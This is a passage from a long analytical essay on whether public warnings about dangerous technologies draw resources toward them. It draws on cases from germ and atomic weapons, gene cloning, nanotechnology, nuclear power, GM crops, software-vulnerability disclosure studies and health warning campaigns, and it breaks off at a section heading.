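In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American intelligence deliberately misled the Soviet Union about American weapons. This was a false claim of capability, so it is closer to Khrushchev's boast about missiles than to a warning, although people sometimes cite it as the same kind of mistake.

Public warnings about biological weapons helped end a large American programme. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described how a "rising tide of concern" in the United States led to Congressional hearings. In November 1969, after a policy review, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do so. Public alarm was not the only cause, since Nixon's advisers also doubted that the weapons had much military value.

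Meanwhile Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans, falsely told Moscow that the United States was continuing a clandestine programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, asked in *Polyakov's Run* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2000) whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever", since the Soviet leadership stepped up its own work in January 1973, around the time the disinformation arrived.

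But Zilinskas dates the decision to build a much larger Soviet programme, based on genetic engineering, to between 1969 and 1971. He attributes it to several pressures, including the Soviet view of its rivals and how its military chose new weapons. Soviet biologists also had a professional motive. Their field had fallen badly behind, and they could get the state to pay for modern genetics by "playing the military card". The documents from the time remain classified, and the scientists who later talked had not been senior enough to know how the leadership reached its decisions.

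Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States, later recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. If so, Polyakov's information confirmed what they already thought. It may have helped people in Moscow win the argument for more money, but the Soviet Union had already been working on germ weapons for more than forty years.

### Szilard's attempt at silence

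The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep the idea of an atomic bomb secret before he warned anyone in power about it. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, several years before anybody knew how to produce one, and applied for patents on the idea. He then asked the British government to keep the patent secret. The War Office saw no reason to do so, but the Admiralty later agreed. Officials had a description of a potentially enormous source of energy, and it did not prompt them to start a programme.

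At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and Szilard's idea began to look practical. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, asking him not to publish results that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Szilard persuaded some colleagues in America to delay their own papers, but Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April.

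Two days after the April paper appeared, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to German military officials that recent physics might make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in existence. They added that the country that used it first would have an unsurpassable advantage. Their letter emphasised potency and rivalry, but it presented the explosive as an opportunity rather than a danger, and they had learned of the possibility from ordinary scientific papers. The same papers alerted physicists in Britain. If Szilard had got his way, governments might have started later, but probably not much later, because several laboratories were close to the same results.

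### Einstein's letter and the MAUD report

After Szilard failed to stop publication, he tried to alert the United States government to the danger. He prepared a letter to President Roosevelt with help from the physicists Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, and Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. Einstein warned that extremely powerful bombs of a new type were conceivable. He closed by pointing out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

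Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, delivered the letter in October. Roosevelt took it as a warning that a rival, Nazi Germany, might blow the Americans up, and he told an aide that it required action.

Roosevelt's response was small. He appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, which approved $6,000 for experimental materials. The Manhattan Project, which eventually produced the bomb, cost about $2 billion. American work on uranium remained modest and rather slow for nearly two years after the letter.

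A much stronger push came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb could be far smaller than most physicists had assumed. They reported this to the British government in a memorandum that was partly a warning. They wrote that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon and that, since Germany might be developing it, the best defence was to have one too. They reached this conclusion independently of Einstein's letter.

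The government formed a committee of scientists, codenamed MAUD, to check the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943, and estimated the cost of the plant. Briggs received MAUD's papers but locked them in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who worked in Birmingham, discovered this when he flew to the United States that summer, and began lobbying American scientists himself.

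Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and Roosevelt authorised a much larger effort to find out whether a bomb could be built. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the official historians of the American atomic programme, concluded that the MAUD report had given Bush and his colleagues the reasonable chance they wanted of something useful during the war already in progress.

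Einstein had told the president that a bomb was conceivable, while the MAUD scientists told his advisers roughly how to judge its cost and when to expect it. In the builder's calculation, the British report greatly raised p, the chance that an attempt would succeed. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor two months later also made it much easier to spend money on weapons. Einstein's letter may have helped by creating an official body that the British could correspond with, but given what Briggs did with the correspondence, it may also have wasted some time.

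### A rival who was not racing

Szilard was right in 1939 that Germany was interested. The German army took over uranium research that autumn, and it had some of the best physicists in the world. But in early 1942 army officials decided that the work was unlikely to produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and handed most of it back to civilian researchers. That June, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicist Werner Heisenberg and offered more support, and was surprised by how little the scientists asked for. Germany had in effect given up on building a bomb just as the Americans were beginning to build on an industrial scale, and its scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

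In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher who studied global catastrophic risks at Cambridge, compares the Manhattan Project with the American missile build-up that followed Khrushchev's boast. In both cases, he writes, brilliant and well-meaning people were convinced that they were racing an expansionist dictatorship. They were mistaken, since the Nazis decided against an all-out bomb project in 1942 and the Soviets decided against a rapid missile build-up in 1958. Belfield believes that the main result was to speed up dangerous technology and increase the risk to humanity. He concludes that people who believe they are in a race should make sure that the other side is racing too.

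The scientists' defence is that they could not have known this in 1941. A German bomb would have been catastrophic, and waiting for proof would have meant losing the race if there was one. Einstein later called signing the letter the one great mistake of his life, but thought the danger from Germany had given him some justification. Belfield's argument is a stronger criticism of the project's later years. By early 1944 British intelligence believed that Germany had no large bomb project. That November an American scientific mission captured papers in Strasbourg that led its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, to the same conclusion. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project at the end of the year because its original purpose no longer applied, but hardly anyone followed him. By then the project was hard to stop, and the war with Japan provided a justification for continuing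 it.

So a warning about a rival can start a weapons programme that continues even after good news about the rival. It is much less clear that the bomb project made the world more dangerous. Without it, physicists might have developed the bomb some years later in peacetime, when governments would have had more time to agree on controls. Stalin might also have got one first. Belfield can show that the scientists were wrong about Germany, but not which of these would have happened.

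### What the missing papers told Flerov

By the middle of 1940 American physicists had eventually agreed to withhold papers on fission, as Szilard had wanted, and for a time this probably helped. German scientists had rejected one promising reactor material and did not see the American results on it, although some historians think its cost would have kept them from using it anyway.

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how Western scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make. He found no response. The journals now contained almost nothing about fission, and the leading American researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

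Flerov had guessed correctly from the absence of papers. When researchers in a field publish constantly and then stop, a reader who already knew the field can tell that somebody thinks it important. The censors could have avoided this only by starting much earlier, before papers were appearing regularly, or by continuing to publish harmless ones.

The Soviet government had already heard of the subject before Flerov's letter. Its spies had been sending reports about the British project since the autumn of 1941, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, had drafted a memorandum to Stalin based on them a month before Flerov wrote. The government ordered work to resume in September 1942, but kept the project small for the rest of the war. Stalin made it an overriding national priority only in August 1945, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, which was better evidence that the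 bomb worked than the letters, reports or missing articles had been.

### Cause and sequence

Showing that a warning caused a programme requires evidence that the builders heard it before they started, and some reason to think they would otherwise have done less. The evidence about Ishii consists of a sequence of events and some hearsay. The claim could be true, but this evidence is too weak to make it the leading example of an attention hazard. The American deception fits the timing of the Soviet expansion in 1973 but cannot explain a decision that Soviet leaders had made earlier.

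Al-Qaeda provides the best evidence that public alarm can draw people to a weapon, because al-Zawahiri said so privately and had no obvious reason to flatter his enemies. This supports the absolute claim, but only for a programme that cost a few thousand dollars and failed. The only traceable effect of Steed's article and Einstein's letter was that each led a government to set up a committee. The weapons came later, after a war or much better technical evidence had changed officials' minds.

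The MAUD report is the only document here that clearly helped to start an enormous programme. Unlike the general warnings that campaigners publish, it was a confidential assessment for a government at war, and its conclusions about feasibility, time and cost mattered more than its alarm. SIPRI considered whether its survey of chemical and biological weapons might transmit dangerous knowledge, and decided that secrecy would mainly keep the public ignorant, because "Governments find things out for themselves". The record of the 1930s and 1940s mostly supports this, but al-Zawahiri's message suggests that al-Qaeda, which was not a government, had not found out for itself.

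These cases are also a biased sample, since people remember them because a programme followed. Historians rarely write about officials who read a warning and did nothing. Nearly every government could read the Geneva Protocol, but over the following ninety years about two dozen states at most had a germ weapons programme, and most of those were small. Terrorists have heard even more warnings, yet after decades of them the US Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021) found "relatively little evidence of past terrorist interest in biological agents".

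## Did public alarm help or hinder civilian technologies?

In 1981 the biologist James Watson published a collection of documents on gene cloning with John Tooze. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that they presented it as a drama that began with calls for a worldwide moratorium and ended, almost eight years later, with a "worldwide boom industry". Watson had helped write the call for a moratorium and later regretted it.

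That account makes it seem that the alarm caused the boom. Such a claim is easier to check for civilian technologies than for secret weapons programmes, because patents, company foundings and public budgets have dates. Civilian technologies also need customers and permits, so alarm can stop them in more ways. Gene cloning and nanotechnology grew after people warned about them, while nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified crops in Europe stalled.

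### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She mentioned the plan on a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, was so alarmed that he telephoned Berg, who postponed the experiment.

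The scientists doing recombinant DNA research warned about it themselves, and very early. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had put new genes into bacteria, which copied them. On 26 July 1974 Berg, Watson and others published a letter in *Science* asking their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

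By then Niels Reimers, who worked in Stanford's licensing office, was already pursuing the commercial possibilities. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces his interest to a *New York Times* article published that May, two months before the letter. The article described how Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow had cloned a frog gene, and suggested that bacteria could produce insulin, but it did not discuss biological hazards. After reading it, Reimers persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Stanford applied in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. In April 1976, after the patent office had accepted most of the claims, Boyer and a young venture capitalist founded Genentech to make medicines using bacteria.

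Reimers learned of the technology's power from an article about its benefits. That article and the warning shared a source, since the reporter had heard about the frog gene from David Baltimore, who was helping Berg plan a response to the hazards. The moratorium letter may also have alerted other investors. But the patent does not support the absolute claim that the warning drew resources to the technology.

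About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with 16 journalists watching. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses or of genetically altering people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a chaotic last morning on which almost everyone agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement.

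The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines ranked experiments by hazard and assigned each rank a type of laboratory, from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, which had airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory.

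None of this reassured the public. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that newspapers, which had largely ignored the subject, began running scare headlines, and that Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 different bills in Congress between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. One would have imposed fines of up to $50,000. None became law, but Maryland and New York passed their own laws.

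Spivak and colleagues suggest that the promise of the research, such as cheaper insulin, may have outweighed legislators' worries. Scientists also lobbied hard. The journalist Walter Sullivan found it ironic that some of those who had first raised the alarm were now convinced the work was safe and trying to weaken Kennedy's bill. A House committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement bill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Because Congress passed no law, the guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, and private companies could ignore them.

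The guidelines still influenced who succeeded. Three groups were racing to clone the human insulin gene, which required a P4 laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who co-founded the company Biogen, took his experiments to Porton Down, the British germ warfare laboratory. A group in San Francisco cloned the rat gene using material that the NIH had not yet certified, and eventually had to destroy the clones. Boyer wanted to avoid P4 work, so Genentech paid two chemists to build an artificial gene, which the rules did not restrict in the same way. One of them, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech made insulin in September 1978, and Yi argues that it might not have won without Asilomar. Patents on the artificial-gene method became fundamental to the industry. The warning changed how insulin was made and perhaps who made it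 first, but we can't tell from this whether it made the industry develop sooner.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, makes the bolder argument that rules prompted by the alarm helped companies grow. In the summer of 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended recombinant DNA work for three months and asked a board of residents to examine it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had read about a planned Harvard laboratory in a local paper and was worried about what might go down the drains. In 1977 the city banned P4 research and set stricter conditions than the NIH had. David Baltimore complained to his university that he could not do some legal research, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere.

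Three years later, Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory anyway, because it wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An executive also said that the battle "has been fought" in Cambridge, whereas nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and Biogen helped to negotiate new ones. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, Somerville refused a permit, and the company gave up on the site. After more trouble in Boston, it too moved to Cambridge. By 2024, 90 communities in the area had passed rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

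This is good evidence that companies facing a frightened public will give something up to get predictable rules. But the alarm itself created much of the uncertainty that the rules removed, so the industry may not have gained overall. California also fits Scheffler's argument poorly. Genentech feared regulation in places like Berkeley and settled in South San Francisco partly for that reason, and the industry flourished there too.

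The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, as researchers found that the dangers were much smaller than they had feared. Berg thought early caution had helped the technology succeed by giving scientists a common set of rules and calming the public. He may be right, but the reassuring results must have helped too. If a modified germ had escaped and killed people in 1977, the same letter and conference might have led to a ban. Recombinant DNA is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people warn about a technology that is as dangerous as they fear.

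### Nanotechnology

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. He predicted that they would bring great wealth, but warned that machines able to copy themselves might run out of control. Nobody was close to building such a machine at the time.

The best-known later warning was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that *Wired* published in April 2000. It appeared too late to have started the American government's nanotechnology programme. Staff from several agencies had been meeting to coordinate their research since November 1996, according to the National Academies' *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, and President Clinton announced the initiative at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000. In his speech, partly reproduced in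 Strange Loop Canon's *A Progress Check*, he proposed $500 million and recalled a question the physicist Richard Feynman had asked more than 40 years earlier about what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Feynman had meant the question as an invitation to researchers, without a warning.

Drexler's influence is harder to rule out, because his book came ten years before those meetings. Nanotechnology Now's *nanotechnology history* says opinions differ on whether his ideas influenced Clinton. Even if they did, his book presented both the promise and the warning, so it would be difficult to show that the warning added to its influence.

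Government funding grew. Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* cites an estimate by the historian Patrick McCray that the government would have spent close to $25 billion by the time President Obama left office. That averages about $1.5 billion a year over the 17 years after Clinton's speech, three times his original figure. But the total exaggerates the amount of new work, because the initiative counted anything between 1 and 100 nanometres in size with novel properties, which included advanced computer chips and several branches of chemistry. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013) describes researchers packaging their ideas to fit the fashionable "nano" prefix, though by then both this practice and the scare stories had slowed.

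Almost none of the money went to the machines Drexler had described. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, argued that Congress had wanted to fund some work on them. It later reported that the government had not funded even the basic experiments that the National Research Council recommended in 2006. In *Dear Mr. President*, Drexler pleaded unsuccessfully for the initiative to make molecular machines a central priority.

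In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) claims that Feynman's vision launched a global race for nanotechnology, and that the scientists who won the funding then turned against that vision. He says they misunderstood its basis, doubted its promise and feared public concern about its dangers. On this account, the vision's promise attracted money to the field, and warnings about its dangers helped steer that money away from the technology Feynman had envisioned.

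Drexler had an obvious interest in this explanation, since the alternative is that his proposal was bad. Prominent chemists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued publicly that his machines could not work, and a funding agency that believed them had reason enough to refuse him funding. People who feared self-copying machines might still count the outcome as a success for caution. But it may only be a delay, because the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, expects mainstream research to lead to such factories eventually.

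### Nuclear power

American nuclear power was already commercial when opposition to it became a national movement. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection of cases in which people passed up a valuable technology, dates the start of the resistance to 1964. That year a California utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault, after local protests.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came too late to explain the slowdown in orders for new American reactors. Orders had fallen to a handful a year by 1975, and the reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Growth in demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities needed fewer power stations of any kind. The accident probably made a recovery much less likely, because it frightened the public and led the regulator to demand expensive changes.

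Protest can raise the cost of a nuclear reactor by delaying it, so the effects of protest and cost are hard to separate. A utility borrows money to build one and earns nothing from it until it opens. If the utility has borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest (invented figures), each year of delay adds $200 million to the bill, whether objectors force more hearings, a regulator orders a redesign, or a builder pours the concrete badly and has to start again. Any of these delays can make the project look too expensive, so high costs alone don't show that opponents were responsible.

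Politics was more clearly decisive in some other countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the explosion at Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. AI Impacts cites such "warning shots" as part of its explanation for why countries held back. It estimates that those countries have given up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, presumably because burning coal and other fuels pollutes the air. The estimate is very rough, but if it is anywhere near right, public alarm slowed a technology down and left the world worse off.

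### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and the first shipments reached Europe soon afterwards. Europeans had reason to distrust official assurances about food, because in March that year the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of saying beef was safe. Environmental groups warned that the new crops might harm health and wildlife.

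Between late 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Supermarkets also removed modified ingredients from their own products, though the law did not require it, so regulation alone does not explain the restraint. Farmers elsewhere found the crops profitable and kept planting them, so cost was not the obstacle, and there had been no accident comparable to Three Mile Island. Europe is therefore a clearer example of public opinion restraining a technology than nuclear power is. But European livestock ate imported modified soya throughout this period, so the restraint partly moved the crops to other continents.

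### Why some grew and others stalled

| Technology | What the public could hope to gain | Who could refuse permission | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Insulin, then local jobs and taxes | The NIH for its own grants, and some towns | A short pause, then rapid growth |
| Nanotechnology | Better materials and computer chips | No single regulator | Growth, but not for Drexler's machines |
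| Nuclear power (United States) | Electricity, which other power stations also supplied | A federal regulator, for every reactor | New orders stopped |
| Modified crops (Europe) | Very little that shoppers would notice | European governments, for every crop | Few crops grown |

Private profit doesn't explain the difference, because seed companies and reactor builders wanted it as much as Genentech did. It may matter more whether the people bearing the risk expect to gain anything. Vellucci had been the fiercest critic of gene cloning in Cambridge, and in 1981 he voted against the rules that let Biogen in. A year later he privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company to come. Scheffler attributes the change to jobs and tax revenue, which the city badly needed after losing its factories. European shoppers got no such benefit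 in return for the risk they thought they were taking.

When a regulator must approve each project, opponents can put pressure on that regulator. Both of the technologies that stalled needed this kind of approval, but so did gene cloning in Cambridge, where the city used its power to set terms. A regulator with the power to refuse can restrain a technology only if its officials want to.

Rivalry between states mattered less for civilian technologies than for the atomic bomb. A country that declines to grow a crop can buy its food abroad, and one that closes its reactors can burn gas, so neither has to fear military defeat. In nanotechnology, Drexler wrote of a global race, and governments may have spent more because others were spending.

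AI Impacts adds other cases in which opponents had a convenient place to intervene. Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate, might be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but scientists and environmental groups have opposed even the experiments it would first require. In a vaccine challenge trial, doctors infect volunteers on purpose to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts blames ethics boards for holding such trials back, apparently because people hold a board responsible for the harm it permits but not for the harm that delay causes. It estimates that between 100,000 and a million people died for lack of these trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, so here too caution may have done more harm than good.

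### The selection problem

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of its dangers to others. It leaves out warnings that people ignored, so it cannot show how often alarm works. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, by contrast, is famous partly because a huge industry followed it.

Suppose that people warn about 100 technologies, of which 20 become large industries, and that 20 out of another 100 technologies become large industries without any warning. In this example, warnings make no difference. Yet someone looking for examples among the technologies that drew warnings could find 20 warnings that backfired, or as many as 80 cases of restraint. To discover that the warnings had no effect, they would also have to study the technologies that nobody warned about, which are the least likely to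 interest them.

Even the classification of cases is open to dispute. Nanotechnology received billions of dollars, but AI Impacts lists it as a possible example of restraint. It can count as a technology that was funded or one that was held back, depending on whether the term refers to the whole field or only to the molecular machines Drexler proposed.

Four cases are also far too few to identify a cause. If a coin toss decided whether each technology had some irrelevant feature, there would be a one in eight chance that the feature perfectly separated the two technologies that grew from the two that stalled. With ten such features, the chance that at least one would do this is about 74%. The patterns in the table's columns on public benefit and permission could easily be coincidences of this kind, especially as the outcomes were known before anyone chose the columns.

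## What do fields with better data show about publicity and misuse?

In computer security, public databases record disclosed software flaws whether or not attackers ever use them, so researchers don't have to rely on famous cases. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed about 100,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, public evidence showed attacks on fewer than 2% of them. For more than two-fifths of those flaws, the attacks began before publication. So unless many attacks went unnoticed, publication prompted attacks on at most about 1% of the flaws.

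A notice about a software flaw publicises a usable fact, because it names the program and the kind of mistake in it, which tells a skilled reader where to start. An advertisement telling teenagers that cannabis is bad for them publicises a general danger. Most of them have already heard of cannabis, and the advertisement does not help them get it, so any harm it does is as an attention hazard. A government that blocks a website publicises the ban, perhaps without mentioning any danger. Warnings about a whole technology mostly publicise a general danger, but the best data are about usable facts.

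### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied what happens when a secret software flaw becomes public. They searched the antivirus company Symantec's records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for programs that Symantec later recognised as malicious. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. For 15 of these flaws, the early attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000.

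A large increase is plausible, because disclosure tells everyone a valuable secret that a few attackers had been using sparingly. But Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, and antivirus companies usually learn to detect an attack only once they know about the flaw. Some of the increase may therefore come from better detection. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. And people often disclose a flaw because they have noticed an attack, so a growing attack can lead to disclosure as well as result from it.

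Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used flaws that were still secret during the study, and became public later, as a comparison group for published ones. They chose 328 flaws at random and looked for attempts to exploit them on 14 decoy computers, during nine periods of about a week in 2002 and 2003. The decoys had no legitimate users, so attacks were easy to recognise. The researchers compared how attacks on the two groups changed from one period to the next, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day.

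Almost all of that average comes from the first three of the eight changes they measured. The estimate fell to 0.11 in a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few popular ones could easily account for much of the result. Decoys also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. Publication probably did attract attackers, but this study gives only a vague idea of how many.

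Software updates that fix flaws, called patches, may also attract attacks. When a company published a flaw together with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days without a patch. Arora and colleagues think that patches help attackers work out how to exploit a flaw. If they are right, a patch protects people who install it promptly but endangers those who don't. However, companies may also hurry to patch the flaws that are easiest to attack, which would produce the same pattern.

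The amount of detail also seems to matter. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws handled through a more limited process. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets. However, a course summary from Temple University reports that the total volume of attacks didn't change and that attackers had only acted earlier. People may choose full disclosure for different kinds of flaw, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it comes closer than the other software studies to testing the effect of usable detail.

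### More flaws but not more attacks

Mosk mainly studies a sudden increase in disclosures of software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and several other large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding such flaws, for use in defence. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms, which could not get the model.

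If each published flaw were equally likely to attract attackers, attacks should have risen as well. The share of flaws that attackers used fell, but that can happen without any change in what attackers do. Suppose attackers use 14 out of 1,000 published flaws, and a firm then publishes 1,000 more that they ignore. The share falls from 1.4% to 0.7%, although attackers still use the same 14 flaws. The number of flaws they use is more informative, and Mosk found no detectable change in it relative to 26 large firms outside China.

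His estimates rule out a doubling of that number but not a moderate change. In the same comparison, disclosures rose by about two-thirds, so attacks could have risen quite a lot without his noticing. He also followed each flaw for at most three months, so the result, though reassuring, is far from conclusive.

Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most promising flaws available. That would also explain why full disclosure led to earlier attacks but not more of them. A busy attacker may switch to a newly published flaw, but he has to neglect another to do so.

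This explanation matters for warnings about a whole technology because the people who might build it are not limited in the same way. An investor excited about the technology can move money out of property or government bonds, and a founder can hire engineers from other industries, so the total effort going into it increases. Even if publicity mostly redirects computer criminals, it could still increase the number of people building AI.

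### How long attackers take

Estimates of how soon attackers respond to a disclosure differ enormously. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites analysts at the security company Mandiant, who put the average at five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. The paper's own data, from a database of flaws with evidence of exploitation, give a median of 298 days between disclosure and the first evidence of an attack.

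The two figures come from different samples and count different things. In the newer data, nearly two-thirds of the "exploitation dates" are the days when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the attacks began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that in their first attempt, 40% of the dates were for the publication of demonstration code, with no evidence of an attack. Correcting this cut the number of flaws that seemed to have been exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

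Even fully accurate dates would not show that disclosure caused the attacks. Both samples contain only flaws that attackers used, and neither shows when attackers would have found them without disclosure.

### Disclosure and repair

People who favour full disclosure expect it to attract attackers, and count on that threat to make companies fix their software. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-written by two of them, which found that companies released patches sooner when flaws became public early. Mosk found no sign that companies responded more slowly when disclosures surged, although he could observe only flaws that they had fixed and disclosed.

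A patch does nothing until people install it. In the decoy study, some estimates showed attacks continuing to rise for a while after a patch came out, which Arora and colleagues attribute to users who were slow to update. Whether disclosure does more good than harm therefore depends on how fast attackers, companies and users respond. Bilge and Dumitras cite two earlier studies of this question. One concluded that disclosure had improved security, while the other, which used a smaller set of data, found no strong evidence that it had. Arora and colleagues describe a theoretical model that supports a compromise, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately and sets a deadline for publication.

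So even in software, where researchers have thousands of cases with known dates, the absolute claim has much stronger support than the net claim. A handful of letters and interviews is unlikely to settle the net claim for AI.

A warning about a whole technology is less useful to a would-be wrongdoer than a notice about a software flaw, but it is also less useful to the people who would have to prevent the harm. A company that learns about a flaw knows which program to change and usually can change it. If a campaigner warns that AI systems may escape human control, no company can fix the problem with a software update. A technical paper that warns about a danger by demonstrating a working method is closer to a flaw notice.

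### Anti-drug advertisements and warning labels

Health campaigns are a better match for general warnings, because their audience usually already knows about the product. Between 1998 and 2004 the United States spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which tried to keep teenagers away from drugs, especially cannabis. For an evaluation published in 2008, Robert Hornik and colleagues surveyed a national sample of young people in four rounds, with about 8,000 in the first and about 5,000 in the last.

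Most of their analyses found no effect. But teenagers who had seen more of the advertisements at one round were slightly less determined to avoid cannabis at the next, and in one comparison they were slightly more likely to have started using it. One possible reason is that the constant advertising made them think everyone else their age was smoking cannabis. If so, the advertisements sent a kind of potency signal, but about the drug's popularity instead of its power. However, the researchers tested many outcomes, and a few small harmful results can turn up by chance, so the evaluation is only weak evidence that the campaign backfired, though it is good evidence that it failed.

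Another study of the same campaign had a more favourable result. According to the review *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, Alvaro (2013) followed 2,993 adolescents for a year and found that those who liked the advertisements later used less cannabis, but only among those who had already used it. Teenagers who were thinking of giving up may have liked the advertisements more, so the study doesn't show that the campaign persuaded them.

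Some general warnings do seem to work. In 1998 Florida began a $78 million anti-tobacco campaign called "truth". *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* describes its advertising as particularly effective in reducing tobacco use among young people. The campaign warned about tobacco but also attacked the conduct of tobacco companies, which may have let teenagers rebel by not smoking.

Experiments on warning labels are similarly mixed. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack reported that warning labels made students more interested in watching violent films. Psychologists call this reactance, a desire to do something because somebody seems to be restricting it. But cigarette labels generally have the opposite effect. In a 2016 review of 37 experiments, Seth Noar and colleagues found that warnings with pictures mostly did more than text warnings to discourage smoking. In a trial published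 the same year, Noel Brewer and colleagues put either picture or text warnings on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Of the smokers given picture warnings, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those given text. The cigarette studies mostly compare two warnings, so they don't show what would happen with no warning.

The difference may depend on what the audience fears and wants. A violent film does the viewer very little harm, and its violence may be the attraction, so the label works partly as an advertisement. Cigarettes eventually harm the smoker. In the builder's calculation, L is large for a smoker and close to zero for a student watching a violent film. An AI company that expects to earn the profits while the public bears most of the danger is in some ways more like the student than the smoker.

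But none of these studies is about competition. A teenager gains nothing by being the first to smoke, whereas a government may gain an advantage by developing a dangerous technology before its rivals, and may start because it hears that a rival has. The health evidence suggests that we should not expect a general warning to backfire just because it draws attention to something, but it provides hardly any evidence about how military leaders would respond.

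### The Instagram block

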